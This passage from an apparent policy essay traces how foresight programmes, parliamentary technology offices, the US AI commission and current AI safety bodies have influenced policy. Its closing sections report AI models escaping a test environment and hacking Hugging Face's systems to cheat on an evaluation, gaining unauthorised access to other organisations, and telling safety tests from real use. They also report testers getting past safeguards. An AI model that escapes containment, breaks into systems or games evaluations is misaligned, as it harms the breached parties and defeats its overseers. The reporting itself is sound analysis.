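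| Hungary | 1997–2001 | International panel with a survey (62 replies) and interviews, three years later | Longer-term thinking; passages reused in later policy documents |
| Malta | 2002–2004 | Analysis of the process against its own objectives | An updated research strategy and a programme to carry it out |

The British projects on computing had modest results. The project on cyber trust and crime contributed to a Cabinet Office strategy for protecting information and to the government's definition of fraud. It may also have encouraged the trade department to make cyber security a priority, though some interviewees thought a change of minister had weakened its effect. Another project identified promising uses of the electromagnetic spectrum. The trade department and the research councils took some account of it in their calls for proposals, but these attracted fewer good applicants than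 they had hoped.

Hungary has the best evidence of delayed influence. The government changed soon after the country's foresight programme, and officials carried out few of the programme's many recommendations. Yet the programme's wording later appeared in documents on transport, health, the environment and information technology, sometimes as whole passages. The evaluators concluded that it had created a "reservoir of knowledge" that officials used when they happened to need a text. This meets the documentary test of influence better than most cases do, but it does not show that officials would have chosen a different policy if they had written the passages themselves.

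Two accounts of the Swedish programme draw on the same 2005 evaluation but differ on how much the programme influenced policy. Havas and colleagues report hardly any direct influence. The synthesis report came too late for the government's research bill, and some officials thought it was party-political. Cassingena Harper lists a major shift in national research policy among the programme's effects. The two accounts may describe the same events. The government was preparing its research bill and an innovation strategy while the programme was running, so all three documents overlapped considerably. A reader could interpret this overlap as influence or as people in the same small country reaching the same conclusions at the same time.

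Havas and colleagues recognise this problem. The people who advise ministries often lead foresight exercises too, so their ideas would have reached the ministry anyway. They quote an admission that some or all of the British programme's successes might have happened without it, perhaps later. (They attribute this to the "US" Office of Science and Technology, but it was almost certainly the British office of that name, which ran the programme.) They answer that a vision many people have developed together is more likely to lead to action than one person's idea, because more people feel responsible for it. That is plausible, but none of the four evaluations tested it. A test would need to compare ideas from foresight exercises with similar ideas that had not gone through one.

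Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Nearly everyone interviewed in Sweden had enjoyed the experience and learned from it, and some expected it to help their careers. Such answers are good evidence that people met each other and liked it, but they don't reliably show whether a ministry spent its money differently, because participants seldom see how a budget is decided and have given up their time for a cause they believe in. The studies were also published too early to see most changes in policy. The British study came out while the programme was still running, and the Swedish and Maltese ones about a year after theirs had ended.

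The evaluators were also fairly close to the programmes. Luke Georghiou's institute in Manchester had helped to run the first British Delphi survey. He took part in the evaluations of the Hungarian programme and Germany's Futur programme, and wrote about Malta's programme with Cassingena Harper, who had led it. Havas had directed the Hungarian programme. They were among the few people who knew the subject well, and they published many unflattering findings, but a sceptical finance ministry would have wanted more independent evaluators.

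In 2003 a panel of German and foreign experts found that Germany's foresight programme, Futur, was meeting its aims and recommended that it continue. The research ministry created a fund for Futur's proposals in 2004, but the programme ended the next year. Cassingena Harper writes that its effect was modest and that companies were especially critical.

After reviewing these and other national programmes, she concludes that no evaluation has conclusively shown foresight improving a country's innovation or competitiveness. One study found that countries with more highly rated foresight also had better innovation scores, but it relied on a survey of the people who managed the exercises, and its author accepted that it could not show cause and effect. Rich countries with strong research systems can afford both good foresight and innovation, which could explain the correlation.

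Foresight seems most likely to affect a decision when the client already has money to distribute. Luxembourg expected its public research funding to grow sevenfold in eight years and had to decide where to spend it. A national foresight exercise, which did not affect the size of the increase, narrowed the options to 19 fields. The government used the results to direct its funding programmes, so the exercise probably influenced how the money was distributed.

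Close interest from a minister also helps. Havas and colleagues credit part of the British programme's influence to the responsible minister's personal involvement, because civil servants then took the time to read the results. But a minister who is too involved can make the work look partisan. Havas and colleagues recommend support that is both "strong" and "distant", and admit that this is hard to arrange.

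### Parliaments that kept their offices

Several European parliaments set up technology assessment offices in the 1980s, partly on OTA's model, and most have lasted longer than OTA did. The French office, created in 1983, is unusual in that its 36 members are deputies and senators who write the reports themselves, with help from staff and outside scientists. Each report therefore has at least one or two readers in parliament who know it thoroughly and want something to come of it. The disadvantage is that members also bring the interests of their parties and constituents to the work.

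British members of parliament raised private donations to start their office in 1989, and Parliament took over the cost in 1993. The office became known for briefings of about four pages, short enough for busy members to read. The German parliament hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its office, so it can change the contractor without closing the office. All three have been much smaller than OTA, so budget-cutters had less reason to notice them.

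Denmark's Board of Technology was probably the most admired abroad. It became famous for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts for several days and wrote its own conclusions. The government withdrew its grant in 2011, and the board carried on as a private foundation. Although its methods gave the public a voice, apparently too few politicians had a reason to defend it. This supports Erica Goldman's argument about OTA that an office needs regular users in the legislature more than it needs a good reputation.

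An office's survival does not prove that it influenced policy, however. In March 2017 the French office published a report on artificial intelligence by a deputy and a senator, who wanted more French research and a public debate free of exaggerated fears. A year later Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy who was by then a leading member of the office, delivered a report on AI to the prime minister, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €1.5 billion for the field. The office could claim some credit for helping to prepare this policy, but Villani had won the Fields Medal and belonged to Macron's party, and the prime minister would probably have chosen him even if the office had never existed.

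## The US National Security Commission on AI: a study that drafted its own legislation

Villani delivered his AI report to a French government that still had four years in office. American officials who studied AI in 2016 ran out of time. In May, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates federal research, set up a subcommittee on AI. It published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a White House report on jobs, came out on 20 December, after Donald Trump had won the election and a month before President Obama left office.

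The NSTC report considered machines with broad human-level intelligence very unlikely within twenty years, but expected machines to outperform people at a growing number of specific tasks. It recommended that regulators adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft, and saw no need for general rules on AI. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) complained that officials had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. The December report was more pessimistic. It estimated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. It called for "aggressive policy action" to help people who lost out, including better unemployment insurance and more training.

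Neither forecast has held up well. Half of the twenty years have passed, and general-purpose language models have made "very unlikely" look overconfident. Much of what these models do best is well-paid office work, which the economists thought fairly safe.

The reports' main problem, however, was that the Obama administration, which had commissioned them, left office. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, said that AI would not displace workers for another fifty to a hundred years and was "not even on our radar screen". The NSTC had wanted its subcommittee to tell senior officials whenever AI passed a milestone, but Trump left the post of White House science adviser empty until January 2019. The reports may have had more influence in China, whose national AI plan of July 2017 resembled them, according to several American analysts.

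The exception was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the NSTC published on the same day as its October report. The Trump administration revised it in 2019, keeping its seven research priorities and adding an eighth, partnerships with industry. The Biden administration added international cooperation in 2023. The plan survived partly because the research agencies' staff had helped write it and kept their jobs when the administration changed. It also included no spending figures, and its priorities were so broad that agencies could meet most of them by continuing their existing work, as the British research councils could with the Foresight panels' list. Since January 2021, a law has required the government to update its AI plan at least every three years.

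### A commission timed to the defence bill

In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House defence subcommittee, as the key lawmaker behind the commission. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so members try to attach proposals that might never get a vote on their own. The commission could therefore count on the same committees writing another act in each year it existed.

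The act told the commission to consider how the United States should advance AI for its security and defence needs, and to cover research, the workforce, ethics and competition with other countries. The leaders of six congressional committees, from both parties, chose twelve of the fifteen members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. The other members included Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; two people who worked for Microsoft and Google; and Steve Chien of JPL, who had led the work on Earth Observing-1's AI software.

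The commission was originally due to finish by October 2020, as C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported, but Congress later gave it another year. Its members chose to issue advice before their final report. They published NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) in March, shortly after the President had sent Congress his budget request and while congressional committees were working on the next defence act. They complained that the White House would not release its breakdown of AI research spending until the summer, too late to help Congress decide the next year's spending.

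A table in the memo listed a sum for each agency and showed whether the money would be new or would have to come from elsewhere in the defence budget. The commission wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research to about $2 billion. It supported this mainly with recent funding figures rather than long-range forecasts. In 2018 the National Science Foundation had spent $165 million on core AI research and rejected another $185 million in proposals that its reviewers had rated highly.

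The commission's staff wrote bill text, mainly for the defence act, and published it in an appendix. OTA had given Congress options and left the choice to members, but the commission gave them complete draft sections with only the section numbers blank. It deferred to Congress's own lawyers on the final wording.

Two senators used the text within three months. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, had founded the Senate's AI caucus. In June 2020 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would require the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to be a lieutenant general or vice admiral and to report directly to the defence secretary. Both provisions closely followed the commission's draft. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose founding director, Jason Matheny,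 sat on the commission, described the bill as inspired by the commission's recommendations.

### Enacted: a shared computer for researchers

The commission worried that university researchers could no longer afford to work at the leading edge of AI. It estimated that the computing for a leading model cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but by 2023 the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train.

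The commission proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students access to computing power, government data and training. A task force of officials, academics and company experts would produce a detailed plan within 180 days. A five-year trial would follow, with $25 million for the first year.

Congress put the task force into the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. The law's list of what the resource might need includes "secured access control", "resident data engineering and curation expertise" and "a user interface portal", all phrases from the commission's draft. But Congress weakened the proposal by requiring the task force to investigate whether the resource was feasible and advisable, and by leaving out the trial and the $25 million.

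Stanford University and a group of other leading universities were also calling for a national research cloud at the time, as the commission acknowledged in a footnote. Congress would probably have ordered some kind of study even without the commission's proposal, though perhaps in a different year and certainly with different wording.

The task force finished in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not pass a bill to set up the full resource. President Biden instead used an executive order to require a trial, which the National Science Foundation began in January 2024 with computing time and other help from federal agencies and companies. The Trump administration continued the trial, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. The proposal took almost four years to produce a working service, which was much smaller than the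 one the task force had planned.

### Changed: chips

In March 2020 the commission's requests on computer chips were fairly modest. The largest were $597 million for a Pentagon programme to secure trustworthy chips, which the Pentagon had already asked for, and $500 million for research at DARPA. A year later, in its final report, the commission proposed a 40 percent tax credit for companies that built chip factories in the United States.

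By then, members of Congress had already proposed the same 40 percent credit in a June 2020 bill, and the defence act of January 2021 had authorised grants for chip factories but did not fund them. In August 2022 Congress provided $52.7 billion, mostly for factories, and a 25 percent credit, which it raised to 35 percent in 2025. The commission gave the bill's supporters a national security argument. They could also point to the chip shortage that had shut down car factories in 2021, and chip companies lobbied hard for the money.

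The government restricted exports more than the commission had advised. The commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop China from buying the machines that print the most advanced chips. It proposed narrower controls on the chips themselves, to prevent uses that violated human rights. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, as well as sales of chip-making equipment. Matheny had worked on technology and security in the Biden White House until that summer, so the commission may have influenced the policy through him. The chip rules have proved less stable than the law on factories. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip that the rules had barred.

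### Dropped: a West Point for programmers

The commission also wanted a US Digital Service Academy, a new university that would train technologists for the civil service. Students would pay no tuition and would work for the government for five years after graduating. VentureBeat listed the academy and a digital corps of part-time technologists among the main proposals in the final report.

Congress never created the university that the commission proposed. In December 2022 it gave a similar name, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, to a defence scholarship programme for students at existing colleges. The commission had helped make the case for this cheaper alternative in March 2020, when it recommended expanding another federal scholarship programme that required graduates to work for the government. A university would have needed a campus, a faculty and yearly funding, while the research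 task force needed only twelve people and a deadline.

### Counting the successes

*National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021) reported that, by the commission's own count, the 2021 defence act included more than 19 of its recommendations. Nobody seems to have published an independent count. The commission had made dozens of recommendations by then, including 35 that it approved in July 2020, so the act probably included well under half of them.

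The tally also doesn't show how much Congress changed. The commission's draft would have established a steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by two Pentagon leaders and the deputy head of national intelligence. The act only allowed the defence secretary to set one up, and left out the intelligence official. The act did give the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center a direct line to the Pentagon's leadership, but the department merged the centre into a new office in 2022. In 2025 it placed that office under the official in charge of research and engineering, ending the direct line the commission had wanted.

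The closest comparison is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law to study cyber security. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative proposals in the 2021 defence act, compared with a usual rate of about 31 percent for commissions that do not follow a disaster. FDD is not a neutral judge, since it now houses the commission's successor, CSC 2.0. But CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments* also report a decline, with the share of the original commission's 82 recommendations that the government had fully carried out falling from 48 percent to about 35 percent in a single year. NSCAI has had no such follow-up, so its figure of 19 reflects only the situation on the day the act became law.

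### Interests, secrecy and China

Several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from their advice. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sold cloud computing or wanted to sell more of it to the government. The commission proposed to build the research resource through partnerships with companies to avoid the high initial cost of a government data centre. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry who had left Google, argued in 2021 that such a resource would make universities more dependent on the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry has a legitimate role in making policy but warn that companies can steer it towards their own interests.

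The commission's conflict of interest was larger than PITAC's because the sums were larger. The commission could fairly defend its expertise, though this wouldn't remove the conflict. Few people outside these companies had built AI systems on a large scale, members of both parties had chosen the commissioners, and several commissioners had no job in the industry.

The complaint about secrecy was stronger. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings in September 2019. By EPIC's count, the commission had held more than a dozen meetings and received over 100 briefings in the previous six months, all behind closed doors. EPIC sued when it got no records. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, explains the two rulings that followed:

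1. The commission argued that it was not a federal agency and so did not have to release records on request. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was an agency, and wrote that "Congress could have hardly been clearer."
2. The commission then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, which would have to meet in public. In June 2020 he ruled that it was both, and compared it to Janus, the Roman god with two faces.

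The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC (2020). By then it had published the March recommendations and the bill text, and Heinrich and Portman had introduced their bill. The public therefore could not watch the commission debate some of its most successful proposals.

NSCAI's *Final Report* calls transparency one of the commission's two guiding principles, citing five public sessions totalling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released records and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It gives these figures without mentioning that a court had ordered the commission to open its meetings and release its records. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) welcomed the proposals for risk assessments and an independent auditor but objected that the commission had not asked Congress to prohibit any use of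 AI. The commission had instead recommended a task force to consider legal restrictions, which postponed the decision.

Other critics disliked the emphasis on China. The commissioners warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes this warning and argues that technology companies exploit such fears to avoid safety rules. But China's government did announce in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commissioners also wrote that the contest was unlike the race to the moon, and they wanted the United States to show that a democracy could use AI while respecting civil liberties.

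No one can properly judge the warning about China, because it applied only if the United States did nothing. American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. That could mean the commission exaggerated the danger or that the chip controls worked.

### How much the forecast mattered

The same forecast supported the task force, the chip money and the academy, so it can't explain why their outcomes were so different. Neither can bill text, since the commission also supplied that with its final report. The task force cost little, two existing agencies could run it, and senators who already cared about AI were ready to sponsor it.

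Of the commission's proposals, the one for research funding relied most on the forecast. The final report called for non-defence spending on AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Only a belief that the country was about to lose its lead could justify such steep growth. By the middle of the decade, the government was spending roughly $3 billion a year, about a tenth of the target.

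Members of Congress were already interested in AI before the commission published anything. Stefanik proposed a commission in 2018, and Heinrich and Portman introduced a bill for a national AI strategy in May 2019. The House science committee wrote most of the law on civilian AI research that became part of the 2021 defence act. The commission's warnings probably helped these members persuade their colleagues, which is partly legitimation. The commission's direct influence was on the details, such as the list of what the research resource should include and the position of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

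Sponsors probably mattered more than drafting. The cyber commission also wrote its own bill text and used the same defence act, but its two chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were sitting members of Congress. That may explain why so many of its proposals passed. NSCAI had no sitting members of Congress and had to rely on allies there. Heinrich and Portman continued to support it after the final report, introducing two more bills to carry out its recommendations. *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, quotes Portman as saying that Congress had created the commission to supply it with ideas and that the commission "has delivered".

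### What is left in 2026

The research resource is the commission's clearest surviving achievement, though Congress has not yet given it the budget the task force wanted. The 2021 provisions on AI research remain federal law in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), and the House science committee has since drafted amendments to them rather than a replacement. The chip subsidies also survive, but the commission deserves only a little of the credit for them.

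The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became head of SCSP, and many others from the commission joined him. As a private organisation, SCSP does not have to open its meetings or files to the public.

Congress copied the model in December 2021, when it created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which drafted the two bills on scientific advice to Congress. U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), the text of the founding law, places the new commission in the legislative branch, where the two openness laws that EPIC used against the AI commission generally do not apply.

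## The public bodies that study AI's future today

None of the public bodies that study AI in late 2026 can make a government or a company act. The EU's scientific panel comes closest, because a formal alert from it lets the European Commission use its powers over a developer, but the Commission doesn't have to use them. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, which both depend on the support of many governments, are not allowed to recommend policies, whereas NSCAI gave Congress finished bill text. The table leaves out GAO, which assesses AI for Congress.

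| Body | Who asked for it | May it recommend policy? | How often it reports | Access to unreleased models | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | No | Yearly, with two updates in late 2025 | None of its own | Over 100 expert contributors |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly | No | Yearly | None | 40 members |
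| EU scientific panel | EU lawmakers, in the AI Act | Yes, to the Commission's AI Office | No fixed schedule; alerts at any time | Only through the AI Office | 60 members with other jobs |
| UK AI Security Institute | British prime minister | Advises ministers and companies | Irregularly | Yes, if companies agree | Over 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year |
| UK Government Office for Science AI scenarios | British government | No | Published in 2023 | None | Unclear |
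| US centre for AI testing (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | Guidelines and voluntary standards | Irregularly; very little since mid-2026 | Yes, if companies agree | $10 million a year |
| OECD work on AI futures | Member governments | Yes | Occasional papers | None | Unclear |

### Reports without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending countries asked for it (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 contributing experts, who had the final say over the content. The British government commissioned the work, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, and its AI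 Security Institute houses the secretariat.

The governments' nominees comment only on technical points. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), neither they nor the report endorse any particular policy. This arrangement suits both sides, because a government can't remove a finding it dislikes and doesn't commit itself to anything by taking part. But it gives officials no proposals to accept or reject, whereas ALPAC and the Alvey committee did.

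The UN General Assembly created a similar panel in August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and will report every year until their terms end in February 2029. The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, but its creation was political. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that when the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and Russia, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel therefore began its work opposed by the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

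Less than five months later, the members had finished the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). They warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities and promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

Two other bodies have written scenarios. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, prepared five scenarios for AI in 2030 in time for the Bletchley summit. They ranged from a world of powerful and unpredictable systems to one called "AI Disappoints", and officials were supposed to test policies against them. At the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, an expert group listed ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities in November 2024. In February 2026 the organisation published four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.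 The OECD often recommends policies, but its members can ignore them.

Many people work for several of these bodies. The European Commission lists Bengio as a member of the EU panel, and he also sits on the advisory board of the UK AI Security Institute. Agreement between the bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions independently.

### Testing models before release

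The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart experiment on the technology itself, which OTA and the foresight programmes never did. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the British institute in 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

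The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee invited four AI companies to give evidence, and its questions included whether the law should require such tests (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has similar access. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had renegotiated to fit President Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers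 may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions shows what a criminal could get if the safeguards failed, whereas a refusal from an ordinary version shows only that they worked that time.

The centre has little money and an uncertain future. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.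 In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt was not complete, since the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre may have kept publishing on foreign models but not on American ones, though a single report isn't enough to establish that. According to the same page, the centre is also meant to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"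 by foreign governments, so it may not want to publicise findings that would support foreign rules.

The White House has also become more closely involved in the centre's work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there, and by November some staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften the findings to suit the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring more money and attention. Both could happen, since Cash and colleagues found that advice often loses credibility as it gains relevance. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing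 framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit group that sued for them.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Union put its panel into law. The AI Act gives the panel two formal powers over general-purpose models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out:

- **A qualified alert.** The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the EU, or that it meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes.
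- **A request for information.** A third of the members, or 20 people, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models, can refuse.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office would not get its full investigative powers until August 2026. In July 2025, Commission officials expected to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But they accepted applications until mid-September and did not announce the members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for ten of those twelve months.

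The panel's power to issue alerts matters less now that the AI Office can investigate without waiting for one, and the panel does not appear to have used it by late November 2026. The Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, but an alert could still be useful if it were reluctant to confront a developer, because officials would have to explain why they had ignored a majority of their own experts. The panel could also help the AI Office with its work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

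Nobody yet knows how far these powers apply inside a company's laboratory. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exemption puts incidents during testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the panel could warn about a dangerous model that the Commission had no power to examine until its release.

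### Effects so far

The clearest effects have been on products. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a way round them.

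These cases pass most of the tests of influence. The findings came before the fixes, the companies credited the testers, and few other outsiders had the same access. The companies might have found the flaws later with their own staff, and they had reason to describe the collaboration as friendly. Even so, the influence was direct, which is rare in the history of futures studies. Testers reported specific defects to the only people who could repair them, no powerful group wanted to keep the defects, and neither company had to delay or cancel a product.

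The EU panel has influenced one investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The panel has contributed questions to these requests since a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies to list every time a model had escaped containment, state whether this had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

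The panel did not cause the investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told its members at the October meeting that the first requests had already gone out. It is unclear which questions came from the panel, and the AI Office's staff would surely have asked some of them anyway. Still, the Commission has acknowledged the panel's contribution in writing, less than six months after appointing its members.

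The International AI Safety Report has influenced policy less, and less directly. In June 2025 a group of academics advising California's governor cited the first edition as evidence. That September the state passed a law that drew on the group's advice and required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But the legislature had already passed a stricter bill from the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, in August 2024, five months before the first edition appeared, and the governor had vetoed it. The international report gave the academics a respectable source for points they could have supported in other ways.

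Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. His work on the report probably informed the code, but he held similar views before either job.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one OECD governments agreed in 2023. That definition came from the OECD's work on common principles, not from its scenarios or its list of future risks. The main visible use of the scenarios has been in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which is also advisory.

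No law, budget or company policy appears to rest on the British scenarios. The government published them alongside its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which it had already announced months earlier. The UN panel has no documented effect on policy either, although its preliminary report is only five months old. The American centre has improved individual products but has led to no known federal rule. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, yet three years after the institute's creation, members of parliament were still asking whether its central activity should be compulsory.

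### How quickly a report goes out of date

The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 with 220 pages and 1,451 references. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the London research institute BISI, highlights the finding that AI agents had reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions. In such contests, the organisers typically hide a short piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable program, and competitors try to extract it, knowing that each puzzle has a solution.

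Less than six months later, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to Stan, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems that ran Hugging Face's service. They did this to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had planted the flaw or told the models there was a way out.

The February statement described success at prepared puzzles. By July, models were breaking into real systems on their own. The statement was still true, because an agent that can do this could presumably also do well in a competition, but an official who treated it as a current measure of the risk would have been badly misled. The comparison shows only that a capability with obvious consequences for policy arrived well before the next edition was due. It does not measure the average rate of progress,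 because it rests on one incident, and a competition ranking is not on the same scale as a break-in.

The competition results almost certainly dated from 2025, so they were at least several weeks old when the report appeared, and possibly many months old. Readers then have to rely on the same edition for about a year. The UK institute estimated in late 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks a model could complete unaided, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. If that rate continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in the year before the next edition. If the evidence was already six months old at publication, it will be eighteen months old when the next edition comes out, and a summary that was accurate when the evidence was collected will understate the task length by a factor of 2^(18/8), or about 4.8.

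Other parts of the February report lasted better. General observations about why measurements fail seem to stay relevant longer than the measurements. The report said that models were learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. It also warned that tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave afterwards, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* records. Both warnings seemed more relevant after July.

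Bengio's team had already recognised that a year was too long to wait between editions. After the first edition in January 2025, they issued two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities in October and one on safeguards and risk management in November. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the second to Australian readers in *Second key update* (2025). The updates made recent evidence available sooner, but both came out within four months of the next full edition. The first took almost nine months to appear, so readers had no update in the spring or summer.

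To report sooner, the UN panel published a preliminary report first. The EU created the qualified alert, which could in principle take days, but even a special meeting of the panel about the July incidents took place some eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Only testing before release lets a public body learn of a capability before the public does. If the results stay secret, as many American ones now do, legislators are no better informed than before. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

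### Forecasting, testing or summarising

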